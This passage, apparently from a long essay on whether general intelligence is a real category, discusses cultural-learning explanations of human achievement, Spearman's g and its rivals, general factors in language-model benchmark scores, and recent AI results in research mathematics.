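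The researchers' choice of ingredients would raise the same difficulty as the choice of reference machine, because a different list of them would make different worlds common. They could repeat the experiment with several lists. If the same learners did best each time, Leike and Hutter's result would matter little in practice, but if the order kept changing, calling a learner "general" would mean little more than that it suited the list used.

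Rob Bensinger's argument about extinction requires only a much narrower range of learning, covering the hard sciences of the actual universe. A machine that learned all of those sciences as well as people do would count as a STEM-level AGI even if it failed in every simulated world with different physical laws.

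## Whether the Moon landing shows general minds or accumulated culture

Nobody has mastered all the hard sciences, and nobody could have reached the Moon alone. Most of Apollo's roughly 400,000 workers understood only their own part of the program. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit such achievements to "the sheer versatility of our minds". Some anthropologists and psychologists give most of the credit to what people learn from one another. If they are right, comparing humans with chimpanzees reveals less about individual brains than Yudkowsky supposes.

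### The cultural explanation

People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, wheels or metal, so the changes that led from their world to Apollo were mostly outside the brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the decisive human trait is cumulative culture, in which people copy useful techniques, keep the occasional improvement and pass the result on. After enough generations, a community has tools that none of its members could have invented. Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) cites Arctic kayaks and Amazonian fishing weirs as examples, and notes that most scholars have instead attributed such tools to humans' superior reasoning about cause and effect.

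One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Amazonian cooks make it safe by a long process of scraping, grating, rinsing and waiting. Badly prepared manioc can poison people so slowly that a cook who skipped a step might save time and notice no harm, so a cook who trusted her own reasoning could do worse than one who copied her mother. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts Henrich's argument that people can hand down an effective technique without knowing why the steps work.

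Henrich also writes about explorers who had good brains but lacked the local culture. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people had long found enough to eat. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo but probably did not prepare it in the way that made it nourishing. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

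The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that humans differ from other animals less in individual brainpower than in a special ability, present from early childhood, to learn from other people and work with them. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish people from apes. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, emphasise written language, which lets strangers build on each other's work across continents and centuries. They argue that many animals have, to some degree, the other ingredients of human achievement, such as invention and inference.

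### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Tomasello helped run the best-known test of this idea. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying the solution to a puzzle. They reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should lead by about as much on the physical tasks as on the social ones.

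The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social trials, the children got 74 per cent right, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The table breaks these averages down by the six groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
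| Cause and effect | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These results count against the idea that humans have a uniform advantage over other apes from an early age. But the averages depend heavily on two short tests. The first was a single attempt to fetch a reward with a stick. 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, but only 23 per cent of the children did. This attempt makes up a quarter of the score for cause and effect. On the other three tasks in that group, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. The second test, learning from a demonstration, had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

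The children were therefore ahead on most of the tasks about causes as well as the social ones, but not on those about space or quantities. Herrmann and colleagues offered a second interpretation of this result. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, and other people's thoughts may be one example. A child who hears a shaken cup rattle has to infer something she cannot see, as does a child who works out what an adult was trying to do. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this ability evolved for understanding people and later spread to physical things. If so, it is a good candidate for the shared mental work that Yudkowsky thinks connects the sciences.

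The age of the children limits what the experiment can show. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-year-olds because they wanted to test children before schooling, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Unlike chimpanzees, children go on to learn algebra. Tomasello would attribute this to culture, but a general reasoning ability that develops later in childhood could also explain it. Equal scores at two and a half fit both explanations.

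The tests may also be too easy to detect the differences that matter for engineering. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Tests that barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee could easily miss a difference in physical reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child.

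### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the weights on its four spokes. Each spoke had one weight, which could be set at any of 12 positions. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two designs and their speeds. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

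The wheels improved a great deal. The first students' final designs took about 29 seconds on average and the fifth students' about 25, when the fastest possible time was about 23. But the average score on the ten questions went from 4.6 to 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, and the wheels improved no faster. The speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start. Most of the theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tended to understand that one better and the other worse.

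CNRS, the French national research organisation, said that copying lets people develop technologies that nobody could have invented alone. This may be true, but the experiment did not test it, because Derex and colleagues did not compare each chain with one person who had 25 attempts.

Two later teams repeated the experiment and found evidence that people did learn how the wheel worked. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the original questions were misleading. One of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between two wheels, was always wrong, but students who expected each answer to be correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon team wrote new questions without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. The team's paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, reports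 that understanding now rose along with speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in Gothenburg. They marked each person's written theory from 0 to 4, and the marks rose by about 0.4 with each of the first four generations. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the original ten questions were not related to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the questions tested the wrong skill, because the participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them.

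The claim that understanding did not improve now looks doubtful. The weaker claim that people can greatly improve a device they only partly understand still holds. Even partial understanding is useful. The psychologist Olivier Morin told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that "learners do not tinker at random" and that the French students had avoided designs that were bad in every respect.

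The experiment is also very different from inventing a spacecraft. Each wheel had four weights with 12 possible positions each, so the experimenters had defined all 20,736 (12⁴) possible wheels in advance. Testing one took about half a minute, and a bad design did no harm. Högberg and colleagues observe that an experiment cannot test for invention if it leaves no room for it.

### Doing something for the first time

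Trial and error works only when people can recover from their errors. Generations of cooks could improve the preparation of manioc because they prepared it every week, but Apollo's engineers had no earlier crewed Moon landings to learn from. They could learn from the robotic Surveyor probes, which had landed from 1966 onwards, and from Apollo 10, whose crew flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface in May 1969. For the rest of the descent, the engineers depended on theory and simulators.

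Shortly before Apollo 11 launched, instructors set off an obscure computer alarm during a simulated landing. The flight controllers mistakenly called off the landing, and afterward they worked out which of the possible alarms were harmless. When alarms of the same kind sounded during the real descent, the controllers told the crew to continue. They had learned by trial and error, but only because somebody already understood the lander and the laws of motion well enough to build a simulator.

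A defender of the cultural explanation can reply that the theory was inherited too, since Newton published his laws of motion in 1687. But someone still had to work out what those laws implied for rockets, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Transylvania each did much of this decades before any rocket reached space. They drew on the same inherited physics and mathematics, which supports Henrich, but they also reached new conclusions that they could not have found by copying successful spacecraft.

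*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly argues that people can copy an everyday technique without understanding it as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job, they often need to know why the technique worked. Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that most accounts of cumulative technology have focused on teaching and imitation and neglected the ability to reason about physical objects.

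A critic of general intelligence does not have to attribute the Moon landing to culture alone. Steven Pinker considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but he also gives individual reasoning a large role. He thinks humans evolved to live in a "cognitive niche", surviving by working out causes and effects, cooperating, and sharing knowledge through language. In his view, these abilities evolved together because knowledge is worth more to someone who can trade it.

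### Whether social learning is a separate skill

The cultural explanation is a strong rival to the general intelligence explanation only if learning from others is a specialised skill. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report growing support for the view that social learning mostly uses general mechanisms. For example, a young animal that sees another handling an object may become interested in the object, but it then has to explore and practise for itself. Natural selection for better social learning would therefore tend to improve individual learning too.

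Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this prediction in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from each other. As predicted, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. But they were also more cautious and gentler with the apparatus, and comparing two species cannot show which of their many differences mattered.

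Burkart and colleagues also reviewed evidence that animals have general intelligence. Among mice, a single statistical factor typically accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores across different tasks. Mice that did well on a standard set of tasks also tended to search a complex maze efficiently. They were better at reasoning by exclusion, which means working out what an unfamiliar item stands for by ruling out the familiar ones.

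The evidence from apes is mixed. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2010, they found separate groups of abilities in both chimpanzees and children, but no general factor in either. In 2014 another team gave 13 of the tasks, some slightly changed, to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and the results were stable when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later.

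Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that a general factor is a statistical abstraction, not a feature of an animal's mind. They are right that correlations between scores do not show what produces them, and human tests have the same problem. A factor that separates clever mice from dull ones also cannot explain why people build rockets and mice do not. The mouse experiments are better evidence against the old view that animals act only on fixed instincts. If mice have some flexible reasoning that they can use on different problems, human generality could be an extension of that much older ability.

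Burkart and colleagues think that general learning and culture depend on each other. An animal that could learn anything would have an enormous number of things it could pay attention to, and it can learn which ones matter by watching its elders. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. If Burkart and colleagues are right, culture is part of what makes a general learning ability worth having.

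### Individuals, groups and the definition of AGI

Apollo could be evidence for three different claims. The boldest is that each able person has a general ability to reason that would work on unfamiliar sciences even without a culture behind it. The second is that only groups reason generally, so NASA could work out how to reach the Moon although no one in it could have done so alone. The third is that people are born with an ability to learn that becomes general only when a culture supplies language, mathematics and examples.

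The claim about individuals has the least support. Burke and Wills could not work out how to live on the local food, and Tsiolkovsky needed Newton's work. No one is known to have made a scientific discovery without a culture, and researchers could not ethically raise a child in isolation to test whether it is possible.

The claim about groups is stronger, because Apollo's engineers divided up the reasoning as well as the work. But groups depend on what their members can understand, and even 400,000 chimpanzees could not make use of a library. Individuals also sometimes understand a problem better than their organisation does. NASA's decision to send down a small lander from lunar orbit owed much to one engineer, John Houbolt, who campaigned for the plan when many of his colleagues thought it reckless. He could compare whole missions without knowing how to build every part of them.

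The idea of a learning ability that depends on culture fits the evidence best. It explains why people with modern brains went so long without science, and why a child from almost any society can learn physics in school. The tests on toddlers and the wheel experiments are compatible with it, though neither rules out the other two claims.

Bensinger's definition of AGI requires the mental machinery for science but not the knowledge, and developers can give a machine much of human culture by training it on the written record. The cultural explanation may therefore be correct about why a person alone is so limited without showing that AGI is impossible.

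If general reasoning belongs only to groups, developers could run many copies of a system and let them divide the work, but this might not reproduce the advantages of a human organisation. Copies of an engineer who overlooked the danger of pure oxygen in an Apollo cabin would probably all overlook it, whereas a group of people with different training might include someone who noticed. Developers could reduce this problem by training the copies differently, but they would then have to pay for some of that training many times.

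The written record also leaves out a lot of practical knowledge. When NASA engineers took apart surviving Apollo-era engines about forty years later, they found that the builders had made adjustments by hand that were missing from the drawings. People pass on skills like these by demonstration, so a machine trained on text would have to rediscover them or learn them from people.

Culture matters less to Bensinger's definition than to his forecast that AI will overtake human scientists soon after reaching their level. If science advances mainly by inspired reasoning, a machine that reasons faster could overtake them that quickly. If it advances mainly by keeping the small improvements that survive testing, as Henrich's account suggests, the machine could quickly absorb what people already know but would then progress only as fast as its experiments allowed.

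Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by training a language model only on texts from before 1890 and asking it how people might reach the Moon. A model that worked out the main results of Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth would have extended its inherited culture as they did. Failure would be harder to interpret, because too few texts from before 1890 might survive to train a capable model.

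## Whether different abilities rise together

Mendeleev could predict the density of gallium because the properties of elements are correlated. If general intelligence is a natural category in the same way, knowing how well a mind does at chemistry should help us predict how well it will do at geology. Psychologists have been studying whether people's abilities are correlated since 1904, and in the past few years researchers have applied the same statistical methods to language models.

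### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The correlation between their marks in French and English was 0.67. A correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that a high score in one subject gives no reason to expect a high or low score in the other. Spearman suggested that every test measures a common ability, which he called the general factor or g, along with something peculiar to that test:

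score = loading × g + specific part

The loading is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlations are then:

- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between vocabulary and arithmetic
- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 between vocabulary and puzzles
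- 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between arithmetic and puzzles

Psychologists cannot observe g directly, so they estimate each test's loading from the correlations. For vocabulary, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 is 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 gives a loading of 0.9. Three tests provide little evidence for the theory, because most sets of three positive correlations fit some set of loadings. A fourth test allows a proper check. If a memory test has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate with the other three at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. There are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs gives 0.3024 each time. If vocabulary and arithmetic had something extra in common, such as long written questions, their correlation would be higher than 0.72 and the three products would no longer be equal.

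People's real scores roughly fit this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and g's share of the variation in scores at 40 to 50 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that estimates of g from separately designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. People's abilities therefore predict one another, but a correlation of 0.5 between two scores leaves three-quarters of the variation in each unexplained by the other.

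### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests could correlate in this way even if no general ability existed. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, and each test draws on 600 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 360 elements, because about 60 per cent of the first test's 600 will also be in the second. If all the elements matter equally, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, which is about 360/600, or 0.6.

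Thomson's model can also reproduce the example with vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. When one test draws on a fraction p of the elements and another on a fraction q, their correlation is √(p × q). If the three tests draw on 81, 64 and 49 per cent of the elements, their pairwise correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as in Spearman's model, so nobody could tell from these correlations which model was right.

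The two models do differ in what would happen if someone tried to change the mind. In Spearman's model, improving g improves every score, whereas in Thomson's, g only summarises how good a person's elements are overall, so raising every score means improving a great many of them. Even in Thomson's model, a developer who wanted an AI with one ability but not another could have trouble separating them. If each ability used 60 per cent of the elements, deleting all the elements behind the unwanted ability would also delete about 60 per cent of those the other needed. Bensinger's argument about extinction therefore doesn't require a single general mechanism, since heavy overlap between many small ones could connect the sciences almost as closely.

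Later psychologists explained the correlations in other ways. In the mutualism theory of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well, for example, can learn more arithmetic from books. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and nearly all of them need the processes that control attention, so a weakness in those processes lowers most scores. Krakauer explains that in these theories, as in Thomson's, g is a statistical summary rather than a single ability that causes people to do well.

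### Why Yudkowsky does not mean g

Yudkowsky thinks g is the wrong thing to study for anyone interested in AGI. He compares it to a "Fly-Q" score that predicts which pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly. Such a score would be little help to someone trying to build the first aeroplane, who would want to know how birds stay up at all. Similarly, g summarises differences among humans, but Yudkowsky wants to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

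A general factor like g can only reflect things that vary among the people who take the tests. If every human had the machinery for science to the same degree, it would contribute nothing to g, which might instead reflect differences in health or schooling. So whether g exists does not settle whether humans have this machinery. Yudkowsky accepts g as some evidence for general intelligence, because he thinks that if general intelligence did not exist, IQ probably would not either. But he considers the comparison with chimpanzees much stronger evidence. This protects his definition from attacks on g, but it also means that a century of research on g gives the definition little support.

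Language models differ much more than people do. Early models could barely write a coherent page, while recent ones can solve competition math problems. Comparing them is in some ways more like comparing species than people, so a general factor among models could be more relevant to Yudkowsky's definition than g is.

### General factors in language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests, including tests of common sense, mathematics and specialist knowledge. All the abilities tended to rise together, and a single factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation.

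Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), they reduced each model's scores to a few of these sums and used them to predict its performance on other tasks.

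Most later studies have found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one across a set of popular tests, although results on tests with similar content, such as mathematics, were related beyond what that factor explained. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70 per cent and found up to two other factors that were larger than chance would produce.

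| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are higher than the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because the share depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the largest component accounts for 60 per cent of the variation with five tests but 51 per cent with forty.

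Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further and gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind it, which places models and tests on the same scale. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get 50 per cent. If s is 0.2 and the model is ten points above the difficulty, it should get about 88 per cent. C is the same for every test, so once some scores have fixed it, the formula predicts all the others. This is the sort of prediction that a natural category ought to allow.

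In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI examined 39 tests and found that the scores closely matched those predicted from the index. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, meaning that models usually ranked in a similar order on both. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. But when Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the newer tests, the largest component accounted for only about half the variation. Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores with estimates from similar models.

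The index is better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. In both cases, the size of an increase depends on the assumptions behind the scale.

### Other reasons the scores might rise together

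Newer models are usually better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a strong correlation. Here are some invented scores:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. Yet across all four models, the two subjects have a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation would be just as high if the developers had improved mathematics and programming through separate work.

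Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each test over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The correlations between the five tests all remained positive, and the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Steady progress therefore explains part of the general factor among these 19 models, but not most of it.

Larger models also tend to do better at most things. Kearns looked at 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to understanding sports. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It dropped to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predictable from the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. He thinks the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects model size.

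Whether to control for model size depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which of two equally large models reasons better should control for it. But Yudkowsky includes bigger brains among the possible causes of human generality, so if enlarging a network improves many abilities, size is one of the common causes he is looking for. A critic could reply that a larger network may simply have room for more separate skills, which would also explain the correlations.

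Shared training data raises a similar problem, because it could make scores in different subjects rise together even if learning chemistry did nothing to help a model learn law. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more and better text will know more chemistry and more law, much as a longer education improves a person's marks in both.

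Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of others, so a sample of thousands may contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used several filters to remove near-duplicates, including one that compared names and sizes. They got much the same results with 591 models as with 2,415, which is reassuring, though models with quite different names can still come from the same original.

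The tests may be too alike to show whether different abilities rise together. Most of them ask for written answers that a computer can check, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many of them measure the same thing. Tests that Epoch AI put in different categories still correlated well, but the main categories were mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are closely related. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, although few models had been tested on both.

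The correlations also depend on which models are tested. None of these studies includes narrow programs such as AlphaFold and Deep Blue, and adding hundreds of them would weaken the correlations or even make them negative. The general factor therefore describes language models, which their developers want to be good at many things. It does not show that abilities must rise together in every possible machine.

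### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that language models are becoming more specialised. The largest component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies adopting different designs and training methods, after a period when they had all been building larger versions of similar models.

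Seven models are too few to settle this. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, so the later models may have had less room to differ. Correlations tend to shrink when the members of a sample are similar. For example, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that improving one skill makes another worse. But with five tests, the subtraction alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, even if no skill interfered with any other. The general factor in his data is almost a plain average of the five scores, so subtracting it leaves how far each score is above or below the model's own average. These differences must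 add up to about zero, so a model that scores above its average on one test must score below it on others.

The exceptions are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks at 0.53. This suggests that groups of related abilities exist beneath the general factor, as they do in people. But the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one, so these groups may only reflect how companies trained their models at the time.

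### A zero for memory

Factor analysis shows which scores rise together, but not whether a model lacks an important ability. To find that out, researchers have to list the abilities and test each one. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of ten from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

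| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The memory tests check, for example, whether a system can remember the gist of a story or consistently follow a user's corrections over time. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues still give scores only for these two models, so their results are little evidence about systems released since 2025.

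Critics can cite this very jagged profile as evidence against a single underlying ability. But a gap may also mean that an otherwise general mind is missing a part. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say he had lost the ability to reason, but he could no longer have learned a new science over several years. General learning of the kind Yudkowsky describes appears to require several parts, and losing one can do great damage while leaving the rest intact.

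The total of 57 may understate how serious GPT-5's gap is. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so strength in reading can make up for a complete lack of memory. If they multiplied the scores instead, both models would get zero. Multiplying would be too harsh for a task such as translating a letter, which does not require new long-term memories, but it may be more accurate for designing a spacecraft, where engineers have to build on what they learned months earlier. Any single total therefore depends on how far one ability can make up for the lack of another, as well as on how the abilities are weighted, which is the general difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise.

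Some gaps are stronger evidence against a shared ability than others. A brilliant physicist may be deaf, so a model's poor hearing is weak evidence about its reasoning. If one ability served all the sciences, it would be much harder to explain a model that could learn chemistry easily but made no progress in geology with the same memory, tools and amount of training. The ten scores cannot show such a gap because one of them, general knowledge, combines the sciences with history and culture.

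The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also hard to interpret. Seven of the ten scores rose, which could have a common cause, but two of those were vision and hearing, which developers can add by training a model on pictures and sound. The other five may have risen because a general ability improved, or because OpenAI worked on each of them separately.

### Scott Alexander's defence and the best objection to it

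The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it is reasonable to treat intelligence as a single quantity even though it has no single essence. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he compares it to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. These abilities go together closely enough for one word to cover them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he accepts that such a word cannot always rank people whose strengths differ. He says people could fairly drop the concept of strength if arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights.

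He thinks intelligence does about as well as strength on this test. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, is 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76. He admits there are exceptions, such as brilliant writers who are hopeless at mathematics.

His main evidence about machines is that scaling raises many abilities at once. Researchers had spent years trying to build knowledge of grammar or vision into AI systems by hand. OpenAI instead trained larger networks on more text, and each generation of its models improved at a wide range of tasks. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both parts of the SAT. The "bitter lesson," as the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls it, is that methods that use more computing power and data outperform clever attempts to program in understanding.

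Scaling is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, because developers made a change and observed its effects. If one change improves translation, arithmetic and programming, those abilities must share at least some causes. But larger models usually had more training data too, and the extra data may have covered each task.

Epoch AI develops this into the best objection to Alexander's view by imagining two worlds in which the test scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but models still get better at all of them because customers want models that can do many things and developers do the work needed for each.

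Alexander's comparison with strength allows for both kinds of cause. He says strong arms go with strong legs partly because some hormones make all muscles grow, which would be a deep cause. Another reason he gives is that bodybuilders exercise every muscle because they want to be strong all over. If most strong people were bodybuilders, arm and leg strength would correlate well, but exercising only the arms would do little for the legs.

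Epoch AI found a hint that abilities rise together because developers work on many of them at once. It came from the second-largest component of the data, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness". Models with high scores on this component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming and on getting models to act on their own. Improving these skills had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, since the component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if improving one skill improved all the others.

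Neither world fits the whole history of AI. AlphaGo's mastery of Go gave it no other skills. Early language models fit the deep world better, because they learned from ordinary web text and still beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Alexander wrote in 2023, soon after that success, and his argument is weaker for later models, whose developers trained them directly on many more skills.

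The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In the deep world, a model with a high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index should do well at a new science. In the contingent world, its score would reflect work done on existing subjects, and it would need more such work to master the new one. Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for," though AI could still become very capable.

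Epoch AI suggests creating an unusual test that no model has seen and checking whether the index predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what is in companies' training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. A developer could avoid this problem by training one copy of a model intensively in chemistry and comparing it with the original at geology, law and programming. If the trained copy improved at all three, that would be good evidence for the deep world. If it improved only on the parts of those subjects that use chemistry, the general factor would probably come more from developers working on everything at once.

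## How AI systems do at science and physical work

Bensinger expected people to automate open-heart surgery in an ordinary operating theatre, or all the scientific work in one hard science, only after building a STEM-level AGI. As of December 2026, no AI is known to have done either, but AI systems have come much closer to doing the scientific work than the surgery.

Bensinger's essay for MIRI also quotes a bolder expectation from Nate Soares, who wrote in early 2021 that the remaining gap between AI and AGI was mostly "intangibles", and that good versions of programming and theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI systems are now very good at proving theorems, so this expectation can be tested.

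### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. AI made this jump in 14 months, much as it had at Go.

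Those problems had known answers, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that claim full or partial solutions to open problems, in fields from number theory to mathematical physics. An unreleased model produced them. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

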